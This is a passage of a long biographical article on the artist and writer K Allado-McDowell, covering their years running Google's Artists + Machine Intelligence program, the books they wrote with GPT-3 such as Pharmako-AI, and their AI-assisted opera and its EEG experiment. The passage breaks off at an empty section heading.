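# K Allado-McDowell: from Google's AI art program to writing, music and opera

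## Early career and the art program at Google, to 2023

K Allado-McDowell is an American writer, artist and musician whose work since 2015 has centred on artificial intelligence (AI). They helped start and then run Artists + Machine Intelligence (AMI), a program in Google's research division that funds artists and pairs them with AI researchers. In 2020 they wrote a book, *Pharmako-AI*, with GPT-3, a text-generating program from OpenAI, two years before ChatGPT introduced such programs to the general public. They have also made records and opera, and they write and lecture on how AI changes people's sense of themselves. Their career is of interest mainly because they worked inside one of the companies that built the technology while it was still obscure, and have since made art with it and criticised it from outside.

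Most sources up to 2021 call them Kenric McDowell, and a reader who wants to trace the early record needs that name.

### Before AMI

Allado-McDowell was at college in the San Francisco Bay Area during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. In a November 2023 interview on the podcast The Good Robot, *Technology, Psychedelics and Healing with K Allado-McDowell*, they remembered working in a coffee shop while people they knew took jobs in the new industry. They were also playing music, and watched the music business collapse as listeners began to share files. Indie bands that had lived on selling 10,000 records at a time could no longer make a living. In *Deepfake Auto-Fiction*, the podcast host Roddy Schrock recalled first hearing of Allado-McDowell in the Bay Area's electronic music scene in the early 2000s.

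They then moved to New York, took a master of fine arts degree in photography at the International Center of Photography-Bard, and spent eight years in advertising before moving to Seattle in 2012. Gray Area Festival's *Kenric McDowell*, a speaker biography from 2017, lists work for the advertising agency R/GA, Nike, the film company Focus Features, the phone maker HTC's innovation group and Google, without dates or job titles. R/GA did a lot of work for Nike in those years, so the list may well mix employers with clients. The biographies also leave out the undergraduate college, the year of the master's degree and the date they joined Google.

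The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, profiled Allado-McDowell in about 2015 as a "machine-intelligence designer and prototyper". Allado-McDowell later described their job at Google as speculative design, which means building mock-ups and telling stories about products that do not exist yet.

The newspaper wrote mainly about their techno music, which they released as Big Phone. An album-like debut, *Feral Phone Myth*, appeared in 2013, and the reviewer ranked the later EP *Black Earth App Worship* among Seattle's best techno releases of the decade. Some of their later concerns were already present. They built tracks with generative sequencing, in which the musician sets rules that produce the notes. In the text accompanying the EP, they wrote that "technology should be an offering to the Earth", since people make it from the Earth's materials. They were also reading Fred Turner's history of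 how the 1960s counterculture fed into Silicon Valley.

### Neural networks and DeepDream

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, a number that sets how much one unit influences the next, and the network learns these numbers from examples. To train a network to recognise pictures, engineers show it a photograph, compare its answer with the correct label, and shift every strength slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After millions of corrections, units near the input respond to edges and textures, and units further in respond to larger features such as eyes, fur or wheels.

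A language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. A person gives it some text to continue, called a prompt. The model ranks the possible next pieces by probability, and the program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. In *K Allado-McDowell in conversation with Dawn Chan*, an interview from spring 2022, Allado-McDowell explained a setting called temperature. Raising it lets the program choose from further down the ranking, so the writing becomes more random. At any temperature above zero, the same prompt can produce different text each time.

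DeepDream, which Google engineers developed in 2015, runs an image-recognition network in reverse. It keeps the trained network's connection strengths fixed and changes the picture instead. The program starts with a photograph or plain noise and measures how strongly a chosen layer of units responds to it. It then works out, for every pixel, whether a little more or less brightness would raise the response, and alters the picture to match. In symbols, if x is the picture and A(x) the strength of the response, each step replaces x with x + η∇A(x), where ∇A(x) is the list of pixel-by-pixel directions and η is a small step size. According to Gray Area, a San Francisco arts foundation, this loop repeats many thousands of times. A patch of bark that faintly resembles an eye looks slightly more like one after each pass, until an eye is plainly visible.

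Alexander Mordvintsev, an engineer in the same group as Allado-McDowell, discovered the DeepDream effect. Nobody at Google designed it as an art tool. In *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence*, the Google engineer Mike Tyka (2016) described it as a way to visualise how networks carry out difficult classification tasks, which also happened to yield "strange, wonderful and oddly compelling images".

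In the summer of 2015 someone leaked one of the pictures from an internal Google social network to Reddit. The file, trippysquirrel.jpg, showed a squirrel that melted into a dog and a slug, with eyes in the wrong places. It went viral. In *On Neural Media*, a talk in San Francisco, Allado-McDowell (2025) called it more or less the first AI-generated image, then narrowed that to the first one that many people saw. The narrower claim is safer, because the painter Harold Cohen had been writing programs that drew pictures since the 1970s. Google published an account of the technique in June 2015, then released the code. Artists such as Memo Akten, Kyle McDonald and Gene Kogan began experimenting with it almost at once.

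### The Gray Area show and the question of who founded AMI

The first public event was on 26 and 27 February 2016, when Google's research division and Gray Area held an exhibition and auction in San Francisco, followed by a day of open talks. Joshua To, a design lead for virtual reality at Google, curated the show. He wanted people who had only seen DeepDream on a phone to see it large, framed and well lit. Ten artists and engineers contributed 29 works. A brochure compared DeepDream to seeing shapes in clouds, and a symbol beside each picture showed which of four techniques had produced it. The most expensive work sold for $8,000, according to Brueck (2016) in *Fortune*, and the auction raised almost $98,000 for Gray Area, which put the money towards scholarships for young artists. FAD Magazine, an art publication, questioned whether a technology company had anything to offer fine artists.

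Biographies of Allado-McDowell usually credit them with establishing AMI. Long Now Foundation's *K Allado-McDowell* dates this to 2015, and the conference SNF Nostos billed them in 2021 simply as "Founder". These biographies share so much wording that they count as one source, probably Allado-McDowell, who also used the verb "establish" in the Good Robot interview.

Other evidence suggests that a group founded the program. Gray Area's *DeepDream Art and Machine Learning Symposium 2016 recap* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a senior machine-intelligence researcher at Google, telling the audience that the show was the "inaugural event" of a collaboration "that we are launching at Google". He also wrote the program's founding essay, which a journal later reprinted as *Art in the Age of Machine Intelligence*. Le Random's *Mike Tyka* and Daily.xyz's *Mike Tyka*, both on art sites, call Tyka a co-founder,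 though artist biographies of that kind have the same weakness as Allado-McDowell's own. Google gave Allado-McDowell the title "Program Co-Lead" in 2021.

The dates conflict less than they seem to. Google's *Supporting the future of art and technology* puts the founding in 2016, the year of the show. But Gray Area needed six months to organise the show with Google, so planning must have begun in the second half of 2015. That December, Textura's *Big Phone*, a record review, still described Allado-McDowell as a designer and prototype developer and did not mention an art program. Allado-McDowell was probably one of at least three founders and the one who stayed to run the program. This fits their most careful wording, in the 2025 talk, that the leaked image "resulted in a program which I led and co-led for eight years".

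### What the program did

AMI was part of a group of about 250 people within Google Research that had its own design team. The group shipped features for products such as the Pixel phone, but much of its work was two to five years from release. Artists in the program got money, technical advice and introductions to researchers. In a 2017 interview with the curator Ben Vickers for the magazine *CURA*, Allado-McDowell described three projects the program had completed that year.

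In one project, the writer and programmer Ross Goodwin mounted a surveillance camera on a car and connected it to a neural network, which generated descriptions of what the camera saw between New York and New Orleans. The trip produced 200,000 words, which Goodwin planned to turn into an art book. Allado-McDowell called the descriptions "dadaistic", which suggests how limited a neural network's writing was in 2017. Allado-McDowell placed the project in the tradition of American road-trip literature, with a machine as the observer.

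*Archive Dreaming*, by the artist Refik Anadol with Tyka, was a room-sized projection of the 1.7 million items in the archive of SALT, an art institution in Istanbul. A neural network arranged the images by visual likeness, so visitors could explore them without following the catalogue's categories. The same model could also produce new images that could have belonged to the archive. Allado-McDowell believed no museum archive had become "generative" in this way before.

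The remaining project was a printed catalogue for a retrospective of Harold Cohen's work at the University of California, San Diego. Cohen wrote his drawing rules by hand, an older approach that researchers call "good old-fashioned AI". Allado-McDowell saw him as a link between AMI and the art-and-technology programs of the 1960s, above all Experiments in Art and Technology, which brought artists together with engineers from Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm. Allado-McDowell had interviewed Bell Labs veterans, including the composer Laurie Spiegel, and concluded from that history that the value of such an experiment may not be clear for some time.

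Support then became more formal. At its 2019 developer conference Google announced grants, with an open call for proposals, and six artists worked with the company's technologists from January to May 2020. Murray and McDowell (2021), in *When artists and machine intelligence come together*, presented the results that April:

- Alex Fefegha's *Hip Hop Poetry Bot* answers everyday questions in rap-like verse.
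- Martine Syms's *Neural Swamp* is a play for five voices on five screens, two of them synthesised from recordings of Syms.
- Allison Parrish's *Nonsense Laboratory* lets visitors respell, blend and mangle words.
- Anna Ridler's *Let Me Dream Again* tries to reconstruct lost early films from surviving fragments.
- Paola Torres Núñez del Prado's *Knots of Code* began with an album of Spanish poetry that imitates the voice of the late Peruvian poet J.E. Eielson, and takes its inspiration from quipus, the knotted cords of pre-Columbian record-keeping.
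- Budhaditya Chattopadhyay's *Dhvāni* is a set of 51 temple bells that respond to the audience.

Fefegha's project is the most instructive of the six because it shows that a network can only learn from what somebody has already gathered. He could not finish it because a full version needed a large public collection of rap and hip-hop lyrics, and none existed. According to Google's *Artists + Machine Intelligence Grants* (2021), he trained a prototype on a personal collection. He launched the piece as a proof of concept and asked musicians to contribute lyrics by Black artists.

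AMI also funded university faculty, with awards dating from 2017 according to Google's *Historical AMI Research Awardees*. Google Research's *Artists + Machine Intelligence (AMI) Research Awardees* lists Beth Coleman of the University of Toronto, among others, for a project on AI and the novelist Octavia Butler. Google puts the total at more than fifty artists and researchers.

### Collaborators and compressed assumptions

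One of Allado-McDowell's two main arguments in these years concerned authorship. In 2017 they gave a talk called "Creativity Beyond Human Creativity" at the Sónar+D festival in Barcelona. CLOT Magazine's *KENRIC MCDOWELL, bringing together humans & machines* summarises its claim that AI systems are collaborators in the creative process and not merely tools. Their colleague Agüera y Arcas preferred a comparison with photography, which suggests a different view, because few people would call a camera a partner even though it changes what artists can do.

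DeepDream and Goodwin's car both count as collaborators if the word means only that a system contributes things the artist did not plan. The case is much weaker if a collaborator has to understand the work, and Allado-McDowell did not really argue that these systems do. They told Chan in 2022 that a language model seems to know every reference but does not understand what anything means or feels like, beyond the written descriptions it has absorbed.

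Their other argument is stronger. They told Vickers that neural networks "literally compress epistemologies into numbers". Somebody has to choose the examples and labels before training starts, and those choices reflect an epistemology, a view of what counts as knowledge. Their example was a network that predicts crime. Its builders must decide what to count as crime, and that decision can reinforce existing bias or change it. Suppose they count arrests. The network then learns where police make arrests, which is not the same as where people break the law. If the police send more patrols to those places, they will make more arrests there, and the new data will seem to confirm the forecast. Nothing in the mathematics corrects this, which is why Allado-McDowell wanted people from outside engineering involved.

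Allado-McDowell said the program worked with artists rather than sociologists or lawyers partly because artists criticise, and partly because they let people experience an unfamiliar idea through the senses. As an example, Allado-McDowell said that after long exposure to AI art they began to think of gender and personal relationships as having many dimensions, rather than as a choice between two poles or a line between them. This is one person's account, and it is hard to know how far it generalises. In Team Human's *Kenric McDowell "The Right Kind of AI"* (2018), an interview with the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, they argued more broadly for bringing artists, musicians and "weirdos" into technology development, so that human imagination leads the technology and not the other way round.

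### The corporate objection

An obvious objection is that a rich company gains prestige by funding artists and gets intelligent criticism of its technology for far less than consultants would charge. The artists depend on the company for money and access to the machines, so they have reason to be polite.

When Vickers raised the long-standing tension between artists and multinational corporations in 2017, Allado-McDowell said it was hard to navigate, in part because of the "extreme power differential". They looked for people inside Google who wanted outside criticism to improve their work, and brought artists to them. They acknowledged that not everyone at the company wanted this criticism, but said enough people did. They described the program as a more rarefied form of what designers call user feedback, one that reaches the company during research, before there is a product. They added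 that the program also valued artists' use of the technology for its own sake.

The reply is candid but incomplete. A critic who speaks only to willing listeners never reaches the unwilling ones, whose decisions may matter most. Allado-McDowell also named no product or research plan that Google had changed because of something an artist said. The crime-prediction example makes this omission more noticeable, because by their own account the stakes went well beyond art. Still, the projects were not advertisements. Goodwin's car made surveillance visible, and Fefegha's unfinished bot drew attention to whose words were missing from the data.

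### Leaving Google

No announcement marks Allado-McDowell's departure from Google, so the date has to be inferred from how they were described at the time. On 20 April 2023 they spoke at the TED conference in Vancouver, and the next day Axios' *When humans and machines share a canvas* (2023) introduced them as an artist who "works at Google" on a program connecting artists with AI. On 11 May, the art podcast The Art Angle's *Google's A.I. Art Guru on the New Age of Disruption* (2023) still linked them to the company in its title. By November, when they spoke to The Good Robot, they introduced themselves as a writer, speaker and musician, and mentioned AMI only as something they had established.

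In the 2025 talk, Allado-McDowell said they had led and co-led the program for eight years. Eight years from 2015 ends in 2023, which fits the other evidence, but eight years from the February 2016 show ends in early 2024. A departure in the second half of 2023 is therefore likely but not certain. None of these accounts gives a reason for the departure or makes clear whether Allado-McDowell resigned. In the talk, they spoke warmly of the program, still using "we", and said it was still running. Google did continue it, making an award for 2024 to Tega Brain of New York University for a book arguing that the environment is not a system.

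## The books written with GPT-3, 2020 to 2023

In 2020 Allado-McDowell took four months off from Google to finish a science fiction novel. Then they got early access to GPT-3 and wrote *Pharmako-AI* with it in about two weeks that summer. The book came out in Britain the same year and in the United States the following spring. They later wrote two works of fiction with the model, *Amor Cringe* (2022) and *Air Age Blueprint* (2023), and let themselves alter its output more freely.

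### Two weeks of writing

In 2020, GPT-3 only continued whatever text it received. It continued a diary entry with more diary, and it could follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both are common on the web pages it had learned from. Today's assistants, such as ChatGPT, normally answer questions because companies train them on conversations.

Allado-McDowell had to impose the conversational form themselves. In a 2020 interview with The Wire Science, *What it's Like to Write a Book With an AI*, they said they typed prompts of 100 to 3,000 words and kept generating while the output interested them. When it didn't, they cut it back, sometimes added a hint about where to go, and tried again, a process they called "pruning". In a February 2023 conversation in the psychedelics magazine DoubleBlind, they said their main rule was to treat the text like a recorded conversation.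 Once they were happy with a passage of their own and had picked the best response to it, they changed neither.

Each day's session became a chapter of *Pharmako-AI*, and the chapters appear in the order they were written. In a note at the front of the book, Allado-McDowell explains that their own words are in a serif font and the model's in sans serif, and that they corrected only formatting and a few small mistakes. The font sometimes changes mid-sentence, where the model completed what Allado-McDowell had begun.

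The fonts are unusually open about who produced the words, but they do not show the continuations that Allado-McDowell threw away, so readers cannot tell whether a striking passage came on the first attempt or the fifteenth. The model's share of the text is also uncertain. Dawn Chan, who later interviewed Allado-McDowell, put it at about half in the Bookforum review *OK, Computer*. The writer Erik Davis, in his newsletter Burning Shore, credited GPT-3 with most of the pages.

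### The elephant seal

The first chapter opens with Allado-McDowell's account of a camping trip to Big Sur, on the California coast. They describe watching an elephant seal bask on the rocks, and suggest that an animal is knowledge about a habitat, compressed by evolution into a living body. They stopped typing after adding that the world loses some of that knowledge when a species dies out.

GPT-3's continuation begins "We need to save those aspects, those smarts", and compares species to books that belong in an "intelligence library". It then cites a recent paper calling for a "Global Apollo Program" on climate change, by scientists at Oxford including the Nobel Prize-winning chemist John Polanyi. Polanyi did win the prize, but he made his career in Toronto, and GPT-3 probably invented the paper. Bookforum noticed that elsewhere in the book the model supplied a plausible name for a "friend"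 who does not seem to exist either.

A few paragraphs later the text includes the phrase "my favorite animal, the elephant seal". In The Atlantic's *'Pharmako-AI' and the Possibilities of Machine Creativity* (2021), the critic Elvia Wilk reported this as GPT-3's own preference. A simpler explanation is that the model was continuing in the voice of its prompt, a first-person account by somebody who had just admired an elephant seal.

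The continuation also describes mind as a wave that is "self-similar across scales", meaning that the same pattern recurs in small things and large ones. GPT-3 retained nothing between sessions, but Allado-McDowell remembered the phrase. Gaian Systems' *The Infra-Human*, a scholarly essay on the book, quotes a passage from nearly a hundred pages later in which they imagine a global culture that preserves "self-similar awareness across scales", which the model then took up again. The book's vocabulary grew in this way, through one person's memory. Some of its images also came back to them in dreams, and they typed those in.

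### Language, ecology and the pharmakon

The seal already contains most of the book's argument. If living things store knowledge, then intelligence is far older and more widespread than humans, and extinction destroys some of it. Later chapters extend the idea to language. They draw on biosemiotics, the study of how living things use signs, to suggest that plants, animals and perhaps even molecules take part in linguistic processes, of which human speech and computer code are recent examples. One chapter recommends ayahuasca, a psychoactive Amazonian brew, as a way to communicate with the planet. The last chapter, "AI Ethics", sets aside whether machines are conscious and considers what they can contribute to life. It proposes symbiosis, arguing that machines cannot live without humans and so there is no contest between the two.

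Much of this depends on stretching the word "language". A seal's thick blubber carries information about the cold water it lives in, but tree rings also carry information about rainfall, and nobody uses them to communicate. To show that such information amounts to language, the book would need to explain who or what interprets the signs, but it mostly relies on analogy. Allado-McDowell told The Wire Science that the best approach was to read the book as science fiction drawing on Californian spirituality, and that they could not claim "philosophical validity" for its ideas. That is a fair way to read the cosmology, but it suits the passages on climate and species loss less well, because readers are plainly meant to believe those.

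The title of *Pharmako-AI* comes from *pharmakon*, a Greek word that means both remedy and poison. In *Fortune*, Alexander and Lichtenberg (2026) apply the word to AI writing and recount the story from Plato's *Phaedrus* in which the god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus as a remedy for memory. Thamus objects that people who rely on writing will stop remembering for themselves. The philosopher Jacques Derrida emphasized the double meaning in his essay "Plato's Pharmacy". Allado-McDowell's more direct source was the poet Dale Pendell, to whom they dedicated the book. Pendell's trilogy on psychoactive plants and drugs, which begins with *Pharmako/Poeia* (1995), mixes poetry, history and pharmacology. Allado-McDowell had once heard him perform several written voices at a reading in Seattle.

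The figure suits a language model because writing takes over some of the work of remembering, and GPT-3 took over some of the composing as well. Allado-McDowell found this exhilarating, but said it felt more dangerous the deeper they went, because the output was changing their beliefs about themselves. The Atlantic reported that at the British launch, Allado-McDowell compared the experience to being on drugs and recalled wondering, "Am I just talking to myself?"

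### Was it the first?

The publisher's blurb for *Pharmako-AI* calls it the first book "to be co-created with the emergent AI". If "the emergent AI" means AI in general, the claim is false. In 2018 Ross Goodwin published the output of his camera-equipped car as *1 the Road*, which *Artificial Fiction* (Bornfree, 2022) calls the first AI-generated novel. In 2016 a Japanese team entered a partly machine-written story, "The Day a Computer Wrote a Novel", in a literary competition, and it passed the first round. The Atlantic traces the practice to 1951, when Alan Turing and Christopher Strachey built a program that composed love letters.

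If the phrase means GPT-3, the claim that *Pharmako-AI* was the first such book is probably true. OpenAI first described the model publicly in May 2020 and restricted access to it, and the book was in print within months. Critics who list its forerunners name no earlier book made with GPT-3, although they could have missed a self-published one. Ignota, the publisher, later used safer wording, calling it the first book published in collaboration with GPT-3.

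According to Wilk, a better reason to single the book out is that Allado-McDowell did not ask GPT-3 to imitate a known style or pass a test. Earlier projects had mostly set out to prove that a machine could write a sonnet or a novel.

### Ignota Books and what became of it

Ignota suited such a book. Sarah Shin and Ben Vickers founded the press in London at the end of 2017, and Shin described it in *Ignota Press Creates Space for the Unknown* as "an experiment in the techniques of awakening". It is named after the *lingua ignota* ("unknown language") that the mystic Hildegard of Bingen devised in the twelfth century. Ignota's first title was an anthology of occult poetry, and in 2019 it reissued Ursula K. Le Guin's essay "The Carrier Bag Theory of Fiction", in which she proposes that the first human tool was a container rather than a spear. The press also ran retreats and rituals, and sold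 an astrological diary. Vickers, who had interviewed Allado-McDowell about AMI in 2017, was chief technology officer of the Serpentine Galleries.

At about the same time as *Pharmako-AI*, Vickers and Allado-McDowell edited *The Atlas of Anomalous AI* for Ignota. They modelled it on the art historian Aby Warburg's *Mnemosyne Atlas*, which arranged pictures from different centuries side by side so that viewers would notice recurring forms. According to Schweitzer Online's *Atlas of Anomalous AI* (2024), a bookseller's description, the editors set AI beside the oracle at Delphi, the *I Ching* and Incan knotted cords. Book Corner lists the philosophers Yuk Hui and Catherine Malabou among the contributors, along with GPT-2 and GPT-3, and also lists pictures by William Blake, Hilma af Klint and DeepDream. Like the seal, the book is meant to make AI look like a late arrival in a long history of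 nonhuman or mysterious intelligence. Placing an oracle beside a neural network can suggest a kinship without showing that it exists, and the two may have little in common beyond being hard to see into.

Ignota closed in 2024, according to Amodern's *Sarah Shin*, and its books went to two publishers. Silver Press, a feminist publisher that Shin had also founded, announced in *Welcome Spiral House Editions!* (2024) that it would reissue four titles under a new imprint. The Bookseller (2024) reported that Ignota's Jay Drinkall was moving there too. Allado-McDowell's books, *Pharmako-AI*, *Air Age Blueprint* and the *Atlas*, went instead to cosmogenesis, which also publishes tarot decks by the artist Suzanne Treister. The distributor's list, Inpress Books' *cosmogenesis*, is tagged with Vickers's name, which suggests that Ignota's two founders, Shin and Vickers, divided the catalogue between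 them.

### Amor Cringe and Air Age Blueprint

*Amor Cringe* began in summer 2021, when Emily Segal of Deluge Books suggested that Allado-McDowell write about cringe, the embarrassment of seeing yourself as others see you. It became a short novel whose narrator lives in the basement of a house full of TikTok performers, films a lover and mocks the footage with roommates, and gets too high to play a big DJ set. The narrator then goes to rehab and turns to a diluted spirituality that may not change anything. Allado-McDowell told Chan that they chose the more cringeworthy option at every decision.

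Allado-McDowell dropped all the rules of *Pharmako-AI*. They mixed their sentences with the model's, deliberately lost track of which were which, and mentioned the process only in the acknowledgements. Nobody can now say how much of the book GPT-3 wrote. In *Silicon Valley Bible*, a hostile review of all three books, Marraccini could not tell Allado-McDowell's writing from the model's either.

The change was partly practical. Allado-McDowell said generated prose tended to become a "drone", with the same character throughout, so they had to add change and conflict themselves. They would leave gaps in an outline for the model to fill, or generate text around a passage and work it back in. They also suspected that readers had been generous to *Pharmako-AI* because it was new, and wanted prose that could compare with a human novelist's. By then they used the model "the way I would a word processor",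 whereas in a 2017 talk in Barcelona they had argued that such systems were collaborators and not merely tools.

*Air Age Blueprint* falls between the two methods. It is a fictionalised autobiography about a Californian filmmaker who becomes a shaman's apprentice in Peru, returns to the United States, gives up all possessions and drives around the country in a van. A character named K then recruits the filmmaker to work on a secret US National Security Agency program called shaman.AI. The filmmaker writes a manifesto with an AI, and excerpts from it appear throughout the book. According to Marraccini, the book again uses the two fonts. Allado-McDowell told DoubleBlind that this time they had allowed themselves to edit, collage and reorder the text, which makes the fonts a better guide to who first produced a sentence than to who made the story.

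Its main theme is contamination, an idea Allado-McDowell took from the anthropologist Anna Tsing, who wrote about valuable mushrooms that grow in ruined landscapes. Allado-McDowell said that a book partly written by AI is contaminated from the start because the technology is connected to surveillance, and that a Californian who studies with a Peruvian shaman is contaminated too. They thought it better to admit this than to look for a pure practice that no longer exists.

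### Admirers and a sceptic

GPT-3 wrote the warning in *Pharmako-AI* that if people use technology only for "new productivity hacks" or to accumulate capital, "we are doing it wrong". Wilk commented "Damn" in The Atlantic, and Davis ended his review with the warning, but Marraccini quoted it as particularly naïve.

Davis was the most enthusiastic. In Burning Shore he wrote that the book was perhaps "an epochal opening move" in communion between humans and computers. He compared GPT-3's voice to New Age channelled literature, in which a medium claims to take dictation from a spirit, because he found both abstract, repetitive and "not quite fleshy". He also saw the danger of mystification and asked whether anyone needed to enchant these machines further. In *AI EEEEEEE!!!* (2023), a Burning Shore essay about his growing fear of AI, he looked back on the book as a first close encounter.

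Chan was more measured. She found the machine's writing obscure and trite in places, inventive and beautiful in others, and compared it to a stoned student in a seminar whose professor keeps bringing the discussion back to earth. Most usefully, she observed that people struggle through difficult prose because they trust that an author meant something by it. Half of this text had no such author, so she did not know whom to blame for the lines that baffled her or thank for those that moved her.

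The admirers had connections to the project. Wilk spoke at the American launch on 1 April 2021, days after her review appeared, and Davis shared a stage with Allado-McDowell for *Air Age Blueprint*. Douglas Rushkoff, who had interviewed Allado-McDowell in 2018, supplied a blurb. They may all have been right, but Marraccini's more detached opinion is useful too.

Marraccini thought the prose too weak to merit attention as literature, and also made two charges that do not depend on taste. The first is that GPT-3 was trained on the scraped work of countless writers, whom the books hardly mention. The second is that *Air Age Blueprint* puts words in the mouths of Indigenous characters while avoiding the politics of doing so. Contamination partly answers the second charge, since the apprentice does ask whether they belong in the forest. But it does not answer the first, because a writer can admit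 that a tool is compromised and still owe something to the people whose sentences went into it. Marraccini is less convincing on the books' faith in the Singularity, a hoped-for leap to superhuman AI. Gaian Systems gives the opposite reading of *Pharmako-AI* and expresses surprise that the machine's text sides with the living planet.

### Is GPT-3 an author?

Only Allado-McDowell's name is on the cover, but the magazine CURA credited its excerpt to "K Allado-McDowell & GPT-3". GPT-3 could be considered a co-author because it produced things Allado-McDowell had not planned, though it may only have returned what they put into it.

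Allado-McDowell called AI a mirror. In HOLO's *K Allado-McDowell on the Surprises of Co-Writing a Book with AI*, they described their amazement when a hand axe appeared in GPT-3's output, because it had for years been their private image of technology shaping thought. They said it almost felt as if the model reflected things they had put into the text subconsciously.

Chance and selection can explain much of this. Suppose each continuation has a 5% chance of touching on something already in the writer's mind. If the writer generates ten, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the writer is likely to keep that one. Allado-McDowell said they were looking for outputs that "resonated with and expanded on" their ideas, so the method itself favoured agreement.

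Another objection is that GPT-3 had never seen a seal or lost anything, so it had nothing to write from. Gaian Systems accepts this but still finds value in GPT-3, because the model draws on the recorded words of far more people than any single author could. Allado-McDowell replied by comparing GPT-3 to tarot, where a card can prompt a useful thought without understanding the question. They told Chan that the randomness, more than the AI, was the oracle. The comparison works for private reflection, but not for the findings of a scientific paper, which people don't seek from tarot cards. GPT-3 is also more likely than the cards to tell people what they already believe, because its output depends on the prompt, while the draw from a shuffled deck doesn't depend on the question.

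A model trained on text that mentions mostly men will tend to mention men, and the twelfth chapter is a small test of this bias. Allado-McDowell noticed that the discussion so far had relied on men such as the novelist William Burroughs and the botanist Richard Evans Schultes, and asked why "GPT or I" had neglected women. The model's continuation expresses regret at losing the story of "the grandmothers of GPT" and "the grandmothers of cybernetics", but the lines The Atlantic quotes don't name any. Soon afterwards the model produced a poem that begins "My grandfather was a machine". Allado-McDowell brought in the novelist Octavia Butler and the theorist Donna Haraway. GPT-3's text includes the question "Why is it so hard to generate names of women?" and a statement of interest in literature that centres women and non-binary people.

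Bornfree calls that last reply a formula, and asks whether the bias a model has absorbed can also become a cure. The chapter gives little sign that it can. When a prompt contains an admission of bias, the model will most likely agree. The session didn't change the model, so the next one began with the same tendencies. Allado-McDowell, not the model, noticed the problem and supplied the names. They had also contributed to it, as they concede with "GPT or I", and their own references to men made the model more likely to name other men. To separate the two influences, someone would have to run the same prompts many times, with and without those references, and count the names. Allado-McDowell claimed only that slow, attentive use might reveal a system's "unaddressed limitations and biases", as it did in this chapter.

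## Music, opera and the extinction exhibition, 2020 to 2025

Allado-McDowell used GPT-3 for books and also for the libretto of *Song of the Ambassadors*, an opera they previewed at Lincoln Center in New York in 2022. It combined the libretto with AI-generated images and a neuroscience experiment on audience members. Their next opera, *The Known Lost*, takes its libretto from the names of extinct species. Visitors to a New York gallery sang parts of the unfinished opera in 2025.

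Allado-McDowell also releases music as Qenric, but little about these recordings is documented. The Center for Book Arts biography, for instance, mentions the name but gives no title, date or label and doesn't describe the music. The techno they made as Big Phone, before joining Google, is much better documented.

### Song of the Ambassadors

The opera *Song of the Ambassadors* is closer to a hymn than a drama. Three singers represent ambassadors to the sun, space and life, and the text praises all three, according to the Digital Storytelling Lab's description of the opera. Its publicity mentions no other plot.

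Costume designer Oana Botez's credits page for *Song of the Ambassadors* lists "Libretto by K Allado-McDowell (with GPT-3)". The brackets suggest that the model had a smaller role, but the credits don't show which lines it produced or how heavily Allado-McDowell edited them. By 2022 Allado-McDowell had already abandoned the strict rules of *Pharmako-AI*, so the libretto may well mix their writing with the model's in a way that readers can't separate, as *Amor Cringe* does.

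Derrick Skye composed the music and performed it with a chamber ensemble. He drew on traditional Ewe music from Ghana, Persian classical music, electronics and environmental sounds. Mary Birnbaum directed and Marcos Lutyens designed the set. Refik Anadol, who had made *Archive Dreaming* with Google's art program, designed the projections.

In their 2025 talk, Allado-McDowell dated the opera to 2020, probably by mistake, since they had just given that year for *Pharmako-AI*. An event listing, Derrick Skye's *Song of the Ambassadors* (2022), dates the performance at Alice Tully Hall to 25 October 2022 and describes the work as an opera "in development", so "premiered", the word some biographies use, is a little too strong. The composer's later listing, Derrick Skye's *Song of the Ambassadors* (2023), records another presentation at the TED conference in April 2023, the week Allado-McDowell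 spoke there. It is unclear how much of the opera that audience saw.

### From brain waves to pictures

During the performance, Shanta Thake, Lincoln Center's chief artistic officer, wore an electroencephalography (EEG) cap. Anadol's system combined her live data with AI-generated images and projected the result onto the stage while the singers performed. The cap's electrodes rest on the scalp and detect voltages, usually some millionths of a volt, that arise when large groups of brain cells are active together. A computer samples these voltages many times a second, and software can then separate slow waves from fast ones and measure the strength of each, reducing the signal to a few changing numbers.

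The published descriptions don't explain how the brain data became images. Anadol might have linked the strength of a slow wave to colour, or to the speed at which shapes moved. The descriptions also differ on what the AI did that evening. According to the 2022 listing, brain data "infused" images that Anadol had designed, which suggests that he prepared them beforehand. According to the 2023 listing, the cap itself created AI-generated projections during the performance.

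The 2022 publicity invited people to find out what goes on in Thake's mind during a concert and to "See for yourself", but no EEG cap can show that. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of a vast number of cells, and a blink or a clenched jaw can produce a bigger signal than the brain does. The audience could see that Thake's signal was changing, but not whether she was moved, bored or distracted.

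### The experiment and the claim of healing

Ying Choon Wu and Alexander Khalil of the University of California, San Diego, ran a separate study that evening. Their team recorded the brain waves and heart rates of preselected audience members and asked them about their experience. The study's stated question was how music affects the body and mind.

Allado-McDowell hoped the scientists could find patterns that went with particular experiences of the music, and wondered, "could you actually compose with states of consciousness?" If a certain pattern reliably accompanied deep calm, for example, a program could detect it and choose or generate music that brought the listener closer to it. At Lincoln Center, Thake's brain waves affected the pictures, but nothing in the descriptions suggests that they affected the score.

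No results from the study seem to have appeared, and the published accounts do not give the number of participants. In July 2024 Wu told The EEGLAB News, the newsletter of a software package for analysing brain recordings, that her group was still working through much of the data from Lincoln Center and from a museum study. She also mentioned a new concert project, with partners she did not name, in which EEG would guide the music as well as the visuals. The *Publications* list of Wu's institute, the Institute for Neural Computation, includes the opera as an artistic production but no paper on its data with Wu or Khalil as lead author.

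Even good results would not settle whether the opera heals its listeners. The 2022 listing advertised "sound healing", and Allado-McDowell told Cornelius (2025) in *The New York Times* that the opera began from the idea of sound healing in a group. The team measured voltage, heartbeat and opinion. A listener's heart may slow because of a long quiet passage, or because the listener has been sitting in the dark for half an hour. People who have come to a healing ritual are also more likely to report feeling better after it.

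To test whether the music healed people, the researchers would have to name the complaint it was supposed to relieve and measure it before and after. They would also need to compare a similar group who sat through different music, or none, and check some weeks later whether any benefit had lasted. The descriptions mention none of this, and the evening gave no evidence that the music healed anyone. It could still work as a ritual, and it may have produced useful recordings of people listening together, which are harder to get than recordings in a laboratory.

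### A list of the dead

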